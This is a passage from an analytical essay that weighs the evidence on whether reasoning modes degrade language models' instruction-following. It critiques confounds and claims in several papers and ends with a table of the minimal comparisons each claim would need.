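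| The test setup produced the gap | Gap closes | Gap changes as traces near the token limit | Stray reasoning text passes minimum lengths and fails comma bans |
| The property under study works | Gap remains | Gap remains at each length | Gains where the property should help |

Switching reasoning off can't show which explanation is right, because each result fits two of them. If the gap closes, the cause may be the reasoning or the scoring, since scoring errors caused by the reasoning trace also disappear when the model doesn't write one. Testers can separate these two by removing the traces from the saved responses, scoring them again, and rerunning any truncated prompts with a higher limit. If the gap remains, the cause may be the reasoning training or the property being studied. To separate those, testers need another model trained to reason in the same way but without the property. When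 the property is a way of training models to reason, the two explanations are the same.

Fu and colleagues report a result that fits three of the four explanations. They observe that four models that don't mark where their reasoning ends generally follow instructions less well than others of similar size. They suggest that the blurred boundary between reasoning and answer leads to poorer compliance. But the four models were also trained differently, and software that strips out reasoning traces can't remove unmarked reasoning.

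Trace length is weaker evidence than the table might suggest. If reasoning makes models worse at meeting the exact-form constraints that Senthil Kumar calls Precision, we might expect longer traces to go with more failures on them. In the Qwen3 runs, the correlation between trace length and passing was +0.18 for Precision constraints and −0.10 for Planning constraints, the reverse of what the average effects suggest. Both correlations are weak, and they pool five model sizes, so differences between models may be mixed in with differences between traces. Senthil Kumar concludes only that trace length is an unreliable guide to success, and the data support little more than that.

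Qwen3 was consistently worse at ending its response with a required phrase when reasoning was on. This is evidence against the scoring error of leaving the reasoning trace in front of the answer, because a complete trace there can't affect how the response ends. Truncation could still explain the result, since a response that runs out of tokens loses its ending.

Researchers who agree that reasoning can harm instruction-following disagree about how. Li and colleagues believe that it draws the model's attention away from the constraints. Qin, Li and colleagues found in *Incentivizing Reasoning for Advanced Instruction-Following of Large Language Models* that plain chain-of-thought prompting lowers scores, which they attribute to superficial reasoning that merely paraphrases the instructions. In their account, the model considers the constraints but gains nothing from restating them.

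Senthil Kumar's measurements of the traces fit Qin and colleagues' account somewhat better. The passage most relevant to the constraint fell in the first third of the trace in roughly 45% to 54% of cases, compared with the 33% we'd expect if its position were random. On Planning constraints, the traces were also more relevant when reasoning turned a pass into a failure than when it did the opposite (2.82 against 1.28 on an arbitrary scale). Only 39 cases fall in the first group, and the search model used to measure relevance can't distinguish a paraphrase from a plan, but the traces evidently did address the rules.

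### Caveats in the papers themselves

Li and colleagues concede that the model pairs are "not fully controlled" but claim that "the performance decline remains evident". The concession applies more to DeepSeek-V3 and R1 than to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which is a single model with reasoning switched on or off. Claude is therefore the better-controlled comparison, and its score drops by less than a point on each benchmark when reasoning is on. R1 scores less than two points below V3 on each. The concession concerns the cause of the decline, but with differences this small, it isn't clear that there is a real decline.

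The sampling settings for the Claude pair are also uncertain. Li and colleagues write that every run used a temperature of 0, but Anthropic doesn't allow that setting with extended thinking. Claude's reasoning run probably used a different temperature, so the pair may not be fully controlled, regardless of any differences in training.

Their larger losses come from prompting. Senthil Kumar supplies the missing qualification that chain-of-thought comparisons have a "prompt-wording confound", which a built-in reasoning switch reduces. But Senthil Kumar's introduction doesn't mention this confound when it cites Li and colleagues and Fu and colleagues for the finding that reasoning can degrade instruction-following. Someone who read only the introduction would think the earlier finding is firmer than the method description implies.

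Fu and colleagues raise a different problem with their own comparison. They found that reasoning models score below their instruction-tuned parents on IFEval and FollowBench, but they write that "confounding factors such as domain mismatch" make it hard to isolate instruction-following. The reasoning models were trained mostly on mathematics, while these benchmarks consist mostly of other tasks. A model might write a poor cover letter because its recent training included few cover letters, not because it is worse at following instructions.

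MathIF was built to remove the domain mismatch, but all 23 models in its main results are classified as reasoning models, so those results don't include a comparison with ordinary models. Running the reasoning models' instruction-tuned parents on MathIF would provide one. If s1-32B trailed Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct by as much on MathIF's mathematics problems as it does on IFEval, domain mismatch would be a poor explanation for the loss, but it would look like the main cause if the gap mostly vanished.

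Senthil Kumar has the most candid limitations section of the three, acknowledging that two model families can't establish a general pattern, that all the experiments use IFEval, and that another researcher could have grouped the constraints differently. The paper recommends only that people who deploy a model with a reasoning switch check the constraints they care about in both modes.

### Titles and abstracts

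*Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control*, by Fu and colleagues, states in its abstract that models which reason more effectively "often struggle to comply with user directives". But across the 23 models in the paper's main table, the correlation between hard accuracy and the share of problems solved without constraints is about +0.77, so the models that are better at mathematics usually comply more. Qwen3-32B, for example, solves the most problems and has the third-highest hard accuracy.

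Some models do fit the abstract's description. Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B, for example, solves 65.5% of the problems but has a hard accuracy of only 15.5%. The positive correlation can't rule out a trade-off within a single model, because large, well-trained models tend to do well at everything. Evidence for such a trade-off has to come from the experiments in which Fu and colleagues changed a model's training or its trace, and those gave mixed results.

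Fu and colleagues see further evidence of a trade-off when they add constraints to the problems. All but two of the 23 models then solve fewer problems, and the largest drop is 23 points. But an extra requirement can make a task harder for any model, and without a comparison to models that don't use extended reasoning, we can't tell whether reasoning contributes to the drop. Fu and colleagues also write in a heading that all the models "fail to obey most user instructions", although 11 of the 23 satisfy more than half of the individual constraints.

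Li and colleagues worded their claim more carefully. The title, *When Thinking Fails*, is broad, but in the abstract they claim only that reasoning "can significantly degrade" accuracy, and they specify that the drops appear with chain-of-thought prompting. Llama-3-8B's 16-point loss is enough to show that this can happen, provided that "reasoning" means asking a model to reason in their particular format. People who cite the paper as evidence of a general effect of reasoning are claiming more than it supports.

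In *ReasonIF: Large Reasoning Models Fail to Follow Instructions During Reasoning*, Kwon and colleagues measured whether models follow instructions while reasoning. A citation can easily drop "during reasoning," which turns the finding into a claim about final answers. Testing that claim would require a different experiment.

Gema and colleagues designed tasks on which longer reasoning lowers accuracy, and their abstract ends by recommending that developers test models at a range of reasoning lengths. A few genuine failures would be enough to justify this recommendation. Senthil Kumar's title, *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts*, fairly summarizes flips in both directions. The abstract's phrase "consistently worsens" is true of Precision constraints in Qwen3 partly by definition, because the grouping is post hoc, as the same sentence discloses.

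Peer reviews could show which controls referees asked for and what the authors added in response, but the proceedings pages for *When Thinking Fails*, *ReasonIF* and *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control* carry no reviews or author replies. The record for *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* only links to a discussion on OpenReview, a website that hosts peer reviews. The published texts give only indirect evidence. The preprint of *When Thinking Fails* reports 15 models in its abstract and the conference version reports more than 20, but the main claim is worded the same in both. The extra models make the average loss more convincing, but they don't separate the effect of reasoning from the effect of the prompt that requests it. Fu and colleagues also kept their title and the claim of a "consistent tension" in the published version.

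### Giving the property too much credit

The developer makes the more familiar mistake by crediting the method with points that come from reasoning. Outsiders often can't check this by running the older model with reasoning, but they can look for signs of the mistake in the published results, starting with output length. If the new model used 2,000 tokens per prompt and the older one used 200, the models used very different amounts of computation before answering.

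Scores by constraint type can be more revealing. Suppose the new model gains 15 points on Planning constraints and loses eight on Precision constraints. The Hunyuan models changed by about that much on average when they switched to reasoning, with no change in their weights. Reasoning would be the better guess, because a method meant to make models more reliable in general would not obviously make them worse at avoiding commas. Gains in both groups would be harder to attribute to reasoning. The pattern comes from two model families on one benchmark, though, so a reviewer could cite it when asking for another run but couldn't use it in place of that run.

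### Dismissing a real effect

The opposite mistake is to reject the result just because the better, newer model uses extended reasoning. Extended reasoning could be a confounder, but its use alone doesn't show whether it raised or lowered that model's score.

For reasoning to explain the whole six-point lead, it would have to raise the older model's score by six points. In the 17 comparisons that Qwen and Senthil Kumar ran on IFEval, the effect of switching reasoning on ranged from a loss of 3.5 points to a gain of 4.7. A six-point gain would be larger than any of these, so a critic who suggests one should give a reason to expect it. The same objection is much stronger on IFBench, because NVIDIA's figures imply gains of more than ten points for both Bolt and Qwen3.5-4B.

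The objection that only one model thinks fails in a different way when the method is supposed to work through reasoning. *Thinking LLMs* (Wu, Lan and colleagues, 2025) introduces a method for training existing models to think before answering general requests, without collecting more human data. If a model trained this way follows instructions better than its parent, the developer can reply that the claim concerns the total effect of adopting the method, and that turning thinking off in both models would be overadjustment.

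This reply has limits. The improvement may come from extra practice on instructions, so the parent model should get the same practice. The parent may also think just as well when prompted to, in which case the training added nothing. And since thinking uses more tokens, a fair comparison would account for them, perhaps by letting the parent use the same number of tokens to generate several answers and choose the best.

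Qin and colleagues give developers a further answer to "it's only the reasoning". After their poor results with plain chain-of-thought prompting, they trained models to reason in a way that suits complex instructions. Suppose a parent model scores 74 when it answers directly and 71 when prompted to reason, while the trained model scores 80 with reasoning and 74 without. The six-point gain then breaks down as

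$$80 - 74 = \underbrace{(74-74)}_{\text{training alone}} + \underbrace{(71-74)}_{\text{reasoning alone}} + \underbrace{(80-74-71+74)}_{\text{interaction}} = 0 - 3 + 9 .$$

These numbers are invented, but they show how both sides can be partly right. The critic would be right that the improvement disappears without reasoning, but reasoning didn't help until the training made it useful, as the developer would argue.

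### The comparison each claim needs

How small an adequate experiment can be depends on the exact claim it tests. All the comparisons below assume that the models answer the same prompts, that the tester removes reasoning traces before scoring the final answers, and that there are enough prompts or repeated runs to detect the expected effect.

| Claim | Smallest comparison that would support it | Remaining doubt |
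|---|---|---|
| Reasoning changes this model's compliance | The same weights with reasoning on and off | The developer may have tuned the modes differently, and the model may still reason when reasoning is off |
| Asking a model to reason changes its compliance | The plain prompt, a prompt with only the answer labels, and the full reasoning prompt | Other wordings may have other effects |
| Longer reasoning lowers compliance | Several reasoning budgets for each prompt, set before the model starts | The budget is itself an instruction, and models follow it loosely |
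| Training a model to reason weakens its instruction-following | Copies of one parent trained on the same problems with and without traces, both tested without reasoning | Answering directly may be unfamiliar to the copy trained on traces |
| The test setup produced the gap | The saved responses scored again, with truncated prompts rerun at a higher limit | Users may face the same limits as the test |
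| The property helps apart from reasoning | Models that differ only in the property, both with reasoning on and both with it off | Any benefit that the property produces through reasoning is left out |
| Adopting the method helps, by whatever route | Models that differ only in the method, at their default settings | The benefit may come from extra tokens or extra practice |
| Reasoning models in general follow instructions less well | Matched pairs from several developers, on several benchmarks | Newer training may change the answer |
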